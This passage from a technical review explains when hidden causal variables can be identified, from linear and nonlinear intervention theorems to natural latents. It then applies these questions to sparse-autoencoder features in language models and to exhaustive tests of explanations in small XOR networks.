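The investigator knows the right-hand side and wants to find the two squares in the middle. The expression splits into two squares in infinitely many ways, one for every rotation, which is the same ambiguity as before.

Now suppose a second data set comes from an intervention that raises the variance of Z₁ to 4. This divides the first square by 4 and leaves the second alone. Subtracting the original expression from the new one gives

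−3x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 0.75x₂² = −0.75(2x₁ − x₂)²

The second square cancels, leaving a multiple of a single square. That square is unique up to scale, so the investigator can conclude that the intervention's target is proportional to 2x₁ − x₂.

A third data set comes from an intervention that cuts the link from Z₁ to Z₂ and gives Z₂ fresh noise of variance 1. This changes the second square from (Z₂ − Z₁)² to Z₂². The difference from the original expression is −8x₁² + 10x₁x₂ − 3x₂², which is not a multiple of any single square. Squires and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in the precision matrix has rank 1 (it corresponds to one square) if the target has no causes among the hidden variables, and rank 2 otherwise. The investigator can therefore infer that the second target has a cause among the hidden variables.

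The rest is subtraction. Removing c²(2x₁ − x₂)² from the original expression leaves a single square only if c² = 1, and that square is (2x₂ − 3x₁)². Removing (2x₁ − x₂)² from the third data set's expression, 5x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 2x₂², leaves (x₂ − x₁)². The hidden variables are therefore proportional to 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Before the intervention, the noise in the second was

2x₂ − 3x₁ = (x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ − x₂)

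which is the second variable minus the first. This is the rule Z₂ = Z₁ + E₂. In other units the coefficient of Z₁ would not be 1, but the rule would be equivalent.

With more variables, the algorithm of Squires and colleagues starts with an intervention on a variable that has no causes, then repeatedly looks for a data set whose difference adds only one new direction to those already found. The investigator does not need to know the number of hidden variables, the targets of the interventions or which data set is the ordinary one. But each intervention must change only one variable, and the mixture must be the same in every data set.

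Without the third data set, the investigator could not have ruled out a model with two unrelated hidden variables, Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁. Squires and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, if a single intervention is missing, even the direction of influence between the hidden variables cannot be determined.

A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without necessarily cutting the links. Suppose the third data set came from one that halved the effect of Z₁ on Z₂. The investigator would find Z₂ − Z₁ and Z₂ − 0.5Z₁, but neither is Z₂. The variable Z₂ − 0.2Z₁ would fit the data as well as Z₂ does, with effects of 0.8 before the intervention and 0.3 after it. One soft intervention per variable therefore recovers only which variables are upstream of which. It cannot distinguish the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ from the same chain with an extra arrow from Z₁ to Z₃, because Z₃ + Z₁ can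 take the place of Z₃. A perfect intervention on Z₃ rules out this substitute, because the target must no longer vary with Z₁ and Z₃ + Z₁ still would.

Even this partial result holds only if a soft intervention changes the effect of at least one cause. If the intervention changes only the variance of E₂, the difference again has rank 1, and the unrelated variables Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁ fit all three data sets.

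Squires and colleagues adapted the algorithm to finite data and tested it on 500 random models, each with five hidden and ten recorded variables. The errors shrank as the number of samples rose from 2,500 to 250,000. The simulated data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so the test shows that the algorithm works when they are true, but not how often they are true.

### Nonlinear mixtures

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) keeps the linear causal rules, with normal noise, but allows nonlinear mixtures. Perfect interventions again determine the full graph, and imperfect ones determine only which variables are upstream of which.

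Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for the causal rules or the mixture. Their main theorem uses pairs of data sets in which the same hidden variable has received two different random settings. Suppose an experimenter draws V₁ from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 in data set A and 1 in data set B. The probability density of a recording x is the density of the hidden values multiplied by a factor for how much g stretches or compresses the space around them. This factor is the same in both data sets, as are the rules for all the other variables, so they cancel in the ratio:

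ln [p_B(x) / p_A(x)] = V₁ − ½

An investigator who can estimate both densities can recover V₁ from the recording, however complicated g is. If they don't know the two distributions of V₁, they still know that the ratio of the densities depends only on V₁. The theorem requires this ratio to always rise or always fall as V₁ increases, so that each value of the ratio corresponds to one value of V₁.

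Repeating this for every hidden variable recovers them all, and the investigator can then infer the arrows from the dependences between them. The theorem requires two different perfect interventions on every hidden variable. The investigator must know the number of hidden variables and which data sets form a pair, but need not know which variable each pair targets. The mixture must be smooth, invertible and free of noise, every combination of hidden values must be possible, and the hidden variables must satisfy faithfulness, which excludes effects that exactly cancel.

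A single intervention on each variable is harder to use, because comparing the intervened data with ordinary data gives a ratio that depends on the variable's normal rule, and therefore on its causes. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) shows that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough if the investigator knows the causal graph and the targets. If each variable gets only one imperfect intervention, a recovered variable may mix the real variable with those upstream of it.

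The interventions must also change the distributions almost everywhere. Liang and colleagues give a counterexample with two hidden variables whose joint density is constant within some region and has the same value there in every data set. Rotating the points in that region around its centre, by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre, mixes the two variables without changing the distribution of any data set.

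For the case where the graph and the intervention targets are unknown, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per variable is enough, but their proof covers only systems with two hidden variables. It also assumes that there are no finely tuned coincidences between the ordinary and intervened rules. In simulations of 50 such systems, the model with the right graph and targets usually fitted new data best, and only that model came close to recovering the hidden variables.

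The nonlinear theorems recover each variable only up to an uneven stretching of its scale, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no data from interventions can remove this ambiguity. Copying a variable's value from another run still has a definite effect, as it did for ReLU units of unknown scale. Setting the variable to zero or doubling it no longer does, because stretching can move zero and can turn a doubling into some other change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that stretching does not affect the strength of a causal link, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when an independent copy of the cause replaces the cause itself.

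| Setting | Main assumptions | Data | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | Independent variables, at most one of them normal; linear mixture | One data set | Variables, up to order and scale |
| Sparse links (Aragam and Ravikumar) | Variables with a limited number of values; all combinations occur; no variable's recorded effects all lie among another's | One data set with distinguishable clusters | Number and joint distribution of the variables; with faithfulness, the graph up to some arrow directions |
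| Paired samples (Brehmer and colleagues) | Smooth, invertible mixture; perfect interventions on at most one variable | Pairs that share their noise, with every variable targeted in some | Graph, and variables up to order and uneven stretching |
| Linear system, soft interventions (Squires and colleagues) | Linear rules and mixture; each intervention changes the effect of a cause, if there is one | Ordinary data and one intervention per variable | Which variables are upstream of which |
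| Linear system, perfect interventions (Squires and colleagues) | Linear rules and mixture | Ordinary data and one intervention per variable | Graph, effects and variables, up to order and scale |
| Known graph (Liang and colleagues) | Smooth, invertible mixture; known targets | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables, up to uneven stretching |
| Unknown graph (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Smooth, invertible mixture; known number of variables; faithfulness | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Graph, and variables up to order and uneven stretching |

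### A test with real light

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data that satisfy the relevant theorem's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. It is a version of the light tunnel, one of two laboratory machines with known causal effects described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The five hidden variables are the three brightness levels and the two filter angles. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values.

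An ordinary model trained with the true settings as labels could predict the settings for new images, so the images contain enough information to recover them. Gamella and colleagues then tested three methods that do not receive the labels, each from a different family, and none recovered the hidden variables consistently.

The first was the method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. It received 60,000 images, with 10,000 from ordinary operation and 10,000 from interventions on each variable. The average correlation between recovered and true variables, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.285 on these images and 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel. The graph it found differed from the true one by an average of 7.6 arrows on the real images and by 2 on the simulated ones.

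A second method looks for hidden variables that several groups of measurements share. It failed to separate the two filter angles, although one group contained an almost perfect reading of one angle. Most of the methods also did poorly on the simulated data, so noise cannot fully explain the failures. Gamella and colleagues report that details such as network architecture and data preparation drastically affected some results.

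These failures don't contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, but they suggest that approximately meeting a theorem's conditions is not enough for current methods, at least on this device. The experimenters chose the causal links between the settings, so the experiment tested only assumptions about the mixture. An ordinary pass through a neural network has no noise, like the simulation in which the first method did well.

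### Variables that two models must share

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that make the same predictions and asks when a hidden variable in one must be a function of the hidden variables in the other. The result requires no interventions but guarantees less than the theorems above.

A natural latent is a hidden variable Λ that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy, for a pair of recorded variables X₁ and X₂, such as two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent among cases with the same Λ. This condition concerns probabilities, so Λ need not lie on a causal path between X₁ and X₂. Λ satisfies redundancy if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. The bicycle's colour satisfies redundancy if either patch is enough to work it out.

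The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The proof is short for variables with a finite number of values. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation but does not determine the colour, so that for one value of Λ the bicycle may be red or blue. Among cases with this value of Λ, some have a red first patch and some have a blue second patch. Since the patches are independent given Λ, some cases must have both. But by redundancy, each patch always gives the bicycle's correct colour, and the bicycle cannot be both red and blue, so Λ must determine the colour.

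Suppose that two models agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, and that the hidden variables of each satisfy mediation. If the first model has a natural latent, it must be a function of the second model's hidden variables, whatever they are. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be translatable in this way. The second model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, because both trivially satisfy mediation. A variable is therefore certain to be translatable only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

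Both theorems tolerate small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the two batches nearly always have the same majority, so someone who knows the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

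Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, agree 90% of the time, and take all four combinations of values. Any variable that can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must then be constant. Conditioning on a constant does not make X₁ and X₂ independent, so the constant is not a natural latent.

The theorem also guarantees recovery of information but, unlike the theorems on interventions, does not recover the individual variables that carry it. If both patches determine z₁ and z₂, they also determine the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two pairs. It also does not predict what happens when someone changes one of the variables.

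The theorem still constrains a network that reads X₁ and correctly predicts the probabilities of X₂, if everything it uses from X₁ passes through one internal state. That state satisfies mediation, so it must determine any natural latent of X₁ and X₂. However, it could determine the bicycle's colour without containing a separate variable for it. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents internally, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

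## What goes wrong when the hidden variables are learned features

Researchers often look for a language model's hidden variables with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The theorems on recovering hidden variables apply to these learned features only if the activations meet certain assumptions, all of which are doubtful here. Most of the theorems assume that the mixture is invertible, which for a linear mixture means that there are no more hidden variables than recorded dimensions. Many require data in which the variables change separately, and some assume that each variable has its own noise. The theorems also assume that there is one true set of variables to recover.

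### More features than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders usually have far more directions than the activations have dimensions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, fit 4,096 directions to activations with 768 dimensions. The reason is superposition, and three features in a plane are enough to show what it does to causal claims. Let the features have the directions

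f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−½, √3/2)

f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each has length 1 and is 120 degrees from the other two, and the three sum to zero. If their coefficients are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the network stores only the two numbers in

a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃

Adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation a unchanged. The coefficients (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (2, 1, 1) all give the activation (1, 0), so the activation alone does not determine the coefficients.

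Since f₁ = −f₂ − f₃, adding feature 1 is the same as subtracting features 2 and 3. Suppose the output Y is the first coordinate of a. Then adding f₁ raises Y by 1. From this same experiment, one researcher may report that feature 1 raises the output, and another may report that removing features 2 and 3 raised it, so those features lower it.

Setting feature 1 to zero causes a worse problem, because the result depends on which coefficients we use to describe the activation. The activation f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, so its coefficients can be (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, −1). With the first set, setting feature 1 to zero leaves f₂, and Y falls from ½ to −½. With the second, feature 1 is already zero, so nothing changes. The effect of feature 1 is therefore undefined, even though we know the effect of every possible change to the activation.

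Sparsity can restore a unique description. If no coefficient is ever negative and at least one of the three is always zero, every activation has exactly one description. Subtracting the smallest coefficient from all three turns any other description of the activation into this one. For example, the coefficients (0, 0, −1) become (1, 1, 0), and setting feature 1 to zero then lowers Y by 1.

If coefficients can be negative, allowing two active features no longer gives a unique description. The coefficients (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2), each with two nonzero entries, describe the same activation. If only one feature can be active, the description is unique again, because the three directions lie on different lines.

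Nelson and colleagues use a general condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property. If D is the matrix of directions, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse list of coefficients z, with δ well below 1. If two descriptions of the same activation each have at most k nonzero coefficients, their difference has at most 2k, and D turns this difference into zero. The condition allows that only if the difference is itself zero, so the descriptions must be identical. For the three directions, δ is ½ if one feature is active at a time. If two can be active, the difference can be (1, 1, 1), which D turns into zero, and no δ below 1 works.

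Sparsity is still an assumption about the network. If all three features had coefficient 1, the activation would be zero, and the sparse description would wrongly show all three as inactive.

### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention can also break the sparsity that gave the features their meaning. Suppose f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, and features 2 and 3 are active with coefficient 1. If a researcher adds f₁, the activation becomes zero. Any sparse reading of the activation will then have all three features off, although the researcher meant to turn on feature 1 and leave the other two active.

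Even when no features cancel completely, overlapping directions interfere with one another. If a later layer measures each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation, adding f₁ raises the measurement of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two by ½. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse a model of this kind. They compare the output after an ideal change to one feature with the output after the change that the overlapping directions produce. Their upper limit on the difference contains a term proportional to

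δ²(d − 1)μ

where δ is now the size of the change, d is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between two different directions.

No arrangement of directions can make this term zero when there are more features than dimensions. With d features in m dimensions, (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1. The three directions in the plane reach this minimum. In Miller and colleagues' main experiment, d was 65,536 and m was 2,304, so the squared dot products between one direction and all the others add up to at least 27 on average, compared with 1 for the direction itself. Each overlap can be tiny, and an autoencoder that keeps only the largest coefficients will discard most of them, but they may still affect later layers of the network.

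Miller and colleagues trained four versions of an autoencoder with different penalties on overlap. They inserted each one halfway through the language model Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and then retrained the model lightly around it. They found 12 features that responded to men's first names and swapped them in 30 maths problems. With 11 possible replacements for each name, this made 3,960 tests. The model used the new name in 74.9% of tests with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% with no penalty, and its accuracy on the problems was about the same in both cases.

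The evidence on side effects is weaker. The strictest penalty lowered a measure of how much the swap changed the use of other features from 0.222 without a penalty to 0.214, but the two milder penalties raised it to 0.254 and 0.235. As the paper acknowledges, the names do not affect the numerical answers, so the experiment did not test features that the calculation depends on. The researchers also retrained the model around the autoencoder, so the results describe the altered model, and the original may not use the same features.

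In another test, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one whose automatic description was about aquarium capacity and fish population size. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the problem. A description based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding that feature elsewhere.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) looks for separate variables in pairs of texts instead. It uses the difference between the two texts' activations, in which every concept that stays the same cancels out. Suppose a change of sentiment moves the activations along a direction s, and a change of topic moves them along t. Some pairs differ only in sentiment, some only in topic and some in both. If a pair differs in one concept, its difference has one nonzero coefficient when written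 in terms of s and t, but two when written in terms of s + t and s − t. Looking for the sparsest description of all the pairs therefore favours s and t.

According to Joshi and colleagues, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary in the data, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always changed together, it could not separate them. An appendix to the original paper shows why steering needs more than a guarantee that the learned directions are some linear mixture of the real ones. If a learned direction were the sum of the sentiment and topic directions, adding it to make a review more positive would also change the review's topic. Undoing the mixture would require, for every concept, pairs of examples that differ only in that concept.

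The guarantee is about how texts differ, and the people who assemble the pairs largely determine those differences. A network's activations may vary with sentiment even if the network doesn't use sentiment to compute the output in question.

### Features without noise of their own

An ordinary forward pass has no noise, so every feature is an exact function of the text. Differences between texts can serve as noise, but the claim that they affect each feature independently is then an assumption about language.

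*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption to recover links between features. In its model, each feature at a given word is a weighted sum of features at earlier words and other features at the same word, plus its own independent noise. The activations are an invertible linear mixture of the features. If the links are sparse and the past affects the features in varied enough ways, the data determine the features up to order and scale. The data also determine the links if no two directly linked features have the same causes among the features at earlier words.

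The method recovered simulated features with an average correlation of about 0.9 in systems of up to 1,024 dimensions. An earlier method that allows nonlinear links ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then applied their own method to Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. In legal texts, they found a link from a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed", which fits the way courts report their decisions.

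The theorem does not guarantee the results in most of the paper's examples. These examples use 3,072 features, but the theorem's invertible mixture allows at most 768. The method's linear encoder calculates all 3,072 features of a word from 768 numbers, so the features' noise terms cannot all be independent.

The links also cannot be causal effects inside the network as it processes a fixed text. All the activations come from one layer, and in a transformer each vector at a layer depends on vectors at the layer before, not on others at the same layer. Overwriting the "appeals" feature would therefore leave the "affirmed" feature at that layer unchanged. The two features vary together because of confounding, since the text and the earlier layers affect both. The recovered links may describe regularities in legal writing, but a causal link between two features in the network would have to connect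 different layers.

### Whether there is one true set

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. When they fitted about 131,000 features to a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two data sets and several kinds of autoencoder. Even at the same level of sparsity, autoencoders with a penalty on large coefficients were more stable than the newer TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

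The learned features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some could replace similar features in the smaller autoencoder. Others improved its reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Leask and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the directions learned by another autoencoder, and found that features from larger dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones.

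This suggests that small dictionaries leave features out while large ones contain features that are not basic. If so, choosing the right size would not produce a complete list of basic features. But an autoencoder also performed the breakdown, and its results may not be unique either. The breakdown shows that a feature can be divided, but it does not show whether the network treats the parts as separate variables.

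Runs can disagree even if a true set of features exists. Each run might find a different part of a much larger set, or training might fail to find the true set. Nelson and colleagues tested the second possibility on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions. Even with an autoencoder that, like the data, allowed negative coefficients, two runs often chose different active features for the same input. On average, 49% of the features active in at least one run were active in both.

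A readable feature is also only weak evidence that the network learned something. Researchers often score features automatically by having a language model describe what activates each one, then checking how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) fitted autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that these scores did not distinguish them from trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so some directions respond to particular words before any training. This result undermines the scores as evidence of learned structure, but it does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

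Deleting a feature and measuring the effect provides stronger evidence. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are easy to match across autoencoders. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer, deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for its word significantly more than deleting a comparable feature did.

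How much deleting a feature disturbs later layers depends on the autoencoder that learned it. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features for the same words in the same models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. One feature in each pair came from GemmaScope, a public collection, and the other from a BatchTopK autoencoder. Deleting the BatchTopK feature generally disturbed later layers more. Cho and colleagues also report that features from a third collection, LlamaScope, are nearly always replaceable, but that result comes from other language models, so differences between the models could explain it.

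### Making dictionaries repeatable

Nelson and colleagues ask when two runs of an autoencoder will agree, without asking whether the learned features are the true ones. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data produce almost the same directions and coefficients, up to order and sign.

For some dictionaries, every encoder provably has an equally accurate alternative that uses different active features for some of the same activations, so agreeing on the directions does not settle which features are active. With the three directions in the plane, for example, one encoder could return (2, 1, 0) where another returns (1, 0, −1).

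The positive theorem uses a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property. With 40 active features among 4,096, verifying the full property would mean checking about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations, so the theorem requires it only for combinations formed from two sets of active features that occur in the data. Features must also appear in varied combinations, with no two always active together, and their coefficients must vary enough. If two autoencoders meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every activation well, their feature directions and coefficients nearly match, and the remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

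They made three changes to the standard TopK autoencoder. The first allows negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need separate directions for a feature and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the relaxed condition. The third replaces the encoder's single step with five, because finding the right sparse coefficients is hard even when the directions are known. The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed on the artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M. Agreement on directions is the average cosine similarity after matching, and agreement on active features is the proportion described above.

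| Autoencoder | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active features | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

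On the artificial data, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less repeatable than the standard autoencoder. Allowing negative coefficients helped on both, but adding the penalty reduced the agreement between two runs on Pythia about which features were active. On image activations from the vision model DINOv2, the penalty raised this agreement from 0.524 to 0.585, while the five-step encoder again reduced it.

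Nelson and colleagues blame the five-step encoder's poor result on the difficulty of training it. The reason may instead be that the activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions. They scaled each activation to length 1, so an error of 0.148 means that the features miss about 15% of an activation's squared length. The artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and the error there was 0.001. The theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small, so the results on Pythia do not contradict it.

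Even if two runs agreed perfectly, their features might not be the variables the network uses, because both runs can be wrong in the same way. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues describe repeatability as a minimum requirement.

### A quantity that does not depend on the dictionary

Another approach is to look for properties of the network that stay the same under a change of coordinates. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat the layers of a transformer as successive moments in time. They choose a list of measurements of the activation vector and find the matrix that predicts their values at one layer from those at the layer before. They count what a word receives from other words through attention as an outside input.

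Suppose that each layer doubles a measurement p and halves another, q. In terms of the sum u = p + q and the difference v = p − q, the same rules are

next u = 1.25u + 0.75v

next v = 0.75u + 1.25v

The two matrices have quite different coefficients but the same eigenvalues, 2 and 0.5, which are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks certain combinations of measurements. Dhor and Chen prove that the data determine the full set of eigenvalues (the spectrum) and that the estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. In tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, the error fell at almost exactly this rate.

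The result requires a list of measurements whose values at the next layer are linear functions of their current values and the outside inputs. If no exact linear rule exists, the method uses the best approximation, and the spectrum can then depend on which measurements are in the list.

The spectrum also gives little information about what a network computes. A layer that doubles its measure of sentiment and halves its measure of topic has the same spectrum as a layer that does the opposite. The directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of removing parts of a model better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Dhor and Chen conclude that the structure they can identify differs from the structure people can interpret.

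### Features that are stable enough for an intervention

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. On this view, features only have to behave consistently under the interventions a researcher can make, even if they are not the network's true variables. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can discover about a network depends on the experiments available to them.

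The reply holds for some interventions. Adding f₁ in the plane raises Y by 1 regardless of the direction's name, so a researcher who has measured this effect can use it. Copying the whole activation from another run also has a definite effect, because it does not require dividing the activation into features.

Removing a feature is different because the researcher has to subtract its direction multiplied by a coefficient that comes from the encoder. For the activation f₁ + f₂, removing feature 1 lowers Y by 1 with one encoder and leaves Y unchanged with another. Each result is correct for its encoder, but neither gives the effect of feature 1 in the network. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish steering, which may only require finding the right subspace, from editing individual pieces of knowledge, which requires finding the individual variables.

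A claim that one feature causes another is even harder to defend this way, because it is about what happens when the first feature changes while the others at its layer stay fixed. In the plane, changing feature 1 while holding features 2 and 3 fixed has no meaning until someone chooses a unique description. Published claims are often ambiguous on this point. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

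They also discuss the argument by Nanda and colleagues that researchers should judge interpretability methods by success on well-chosen test tasks. They respond that such success is informative only if the features behave the same way elsewhere, and they cite classifiers that were built on autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. Identifiability would not fully solve this problem, because later layers are nonlinear and even a correctly identified variable may have a different effect on new inputs. But it helps researchers see which assumptions to check, such as whether sentiment and topic ever varied separately in the data used to learn the features.

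## Exhaustive tests on small networks

Nobody can try every description of a large network, so when two sparse autoencoders disagree about a language model's features, an incomplete search may be the reason. In a network with six hidden units, a computer can try them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether only one explanation passes the usual tests of mechanistic interpretability.

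The tests used networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers could read and change every unit. Their main assumption was that an explanation had to be a combination of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT.

### Searching for circuits and for algorithms

Researchers often look for a circuit and then work out what its parts do. To copy this approach, Méloux and colleagues tested each possible sub-network by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained on the XOR inputs. They called a circuit perfect if it gave the right answer on every input.

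For each perfect circuit, they then looked for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to every unit. For example, in the five-variable XOR network from earlier sections, the unit H₁ = max(0, X₁ + X₂) takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", H₁ is an OR gate, and if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. H₂ is positive only on the input (1, 1), so it is an AND gate. The two units can't both be AND gates, because the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would then give the same pair of readings but different outputs. The interpretation works if H₁ is an OR gate, and the output is then "OR and not AND".

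The other approach starts from an algorithm and looks for units that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR using up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT gates. For a given formula, they assigned the intermediate gates to different units and measured the interchange intervention accuracy of each assignment.

### Interchange intervention accuracy by hand

Suppose someone claims that a group of units U in a network N plays the role of a variable V in an algorithm A. Let the base b be the input to the run that we change, and the source s the input to the run that supplies the copied value. With n possible inputs, the proportion of successful interchange interventions is

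IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ A(b; V ← V(s)) = N(b; U ← U(s)) ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

We can test whether H₂ matches AND in the algorithm "OR and not AND", counting any network output above ½ as 1. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the algorithm keeps OR at 1 and changes AND from 1 to 0, so it outputs 1. In the network, changing H₂ from 1 to 0 on the base input gives 2, as before. This counts as 1, so the network and the algorithm agree. They also agree on the other 15 pairs of base and source inputs, and H₁ passes all 16 tests when matched to OR.

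Without the rounding, the network outputs −2, −1 or 2 on six of the pairs, where the algorithm gives 0 or 1, and the accuracy for H₂ falls to 10/16. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial points out that a network can be right on every input and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy.

This test can reject explanations that the search for interpretations accepts. For example, a rival algorithm might also compute OR and AND but combine them with XOR. Its output differs from that of "OR and not AND" only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which no input produces. Copying H₂ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) produces this combination. The network then outputs −2, which counts as 0, but the rival algorithm outputs 1. The rival algorithm's accuracy is therefore 15/16.

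### How many explanations survived

In their main example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting instead from candidate algorithms, they tested only two by hand. Both fitted the network perfectly, with a combined 159 perfect minimal mappings, excluding mappings contained in others.

The counts overstate how much some of these explanations differ. An appendix describes a second XOR network with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. These 24 contain only six different assignments of 0s and 1s to the hidden units on the four inputs. Interpretations that share an assignment differ only in the gates they give the units, and those gates would behave differently only on combinations that never occur, as with the rival algorithm above.

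In the same network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. The four formulas form two pairs. Within each pair, De Morgan's laws, which exchange AND and OR by moving negations, turn one formula into the other with the same units in the same roles. Counting equivalent mappings once leaves six, which still differ in which of two units computes OR and whether the explanation needs a gate in the second hidden layer. Anyone who wanted to change the network's OR value would need to know which unit computes it.

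As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The real totals for circuits are higher, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

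Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. It probably fell because a network computing more gates has fewer spare units.

Changes to the training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of algorithms that fitted hardly changed. Multiple explanations also appeared in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so training is not the cause.

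Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, three hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output and found 3,209 circuits that gave valid results. Joining any of these to the complete earlier part makes a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. However, these circuits differ only in the last few units, where the network is about as small as the XOR examples, so the result gives little information about the wide layers.

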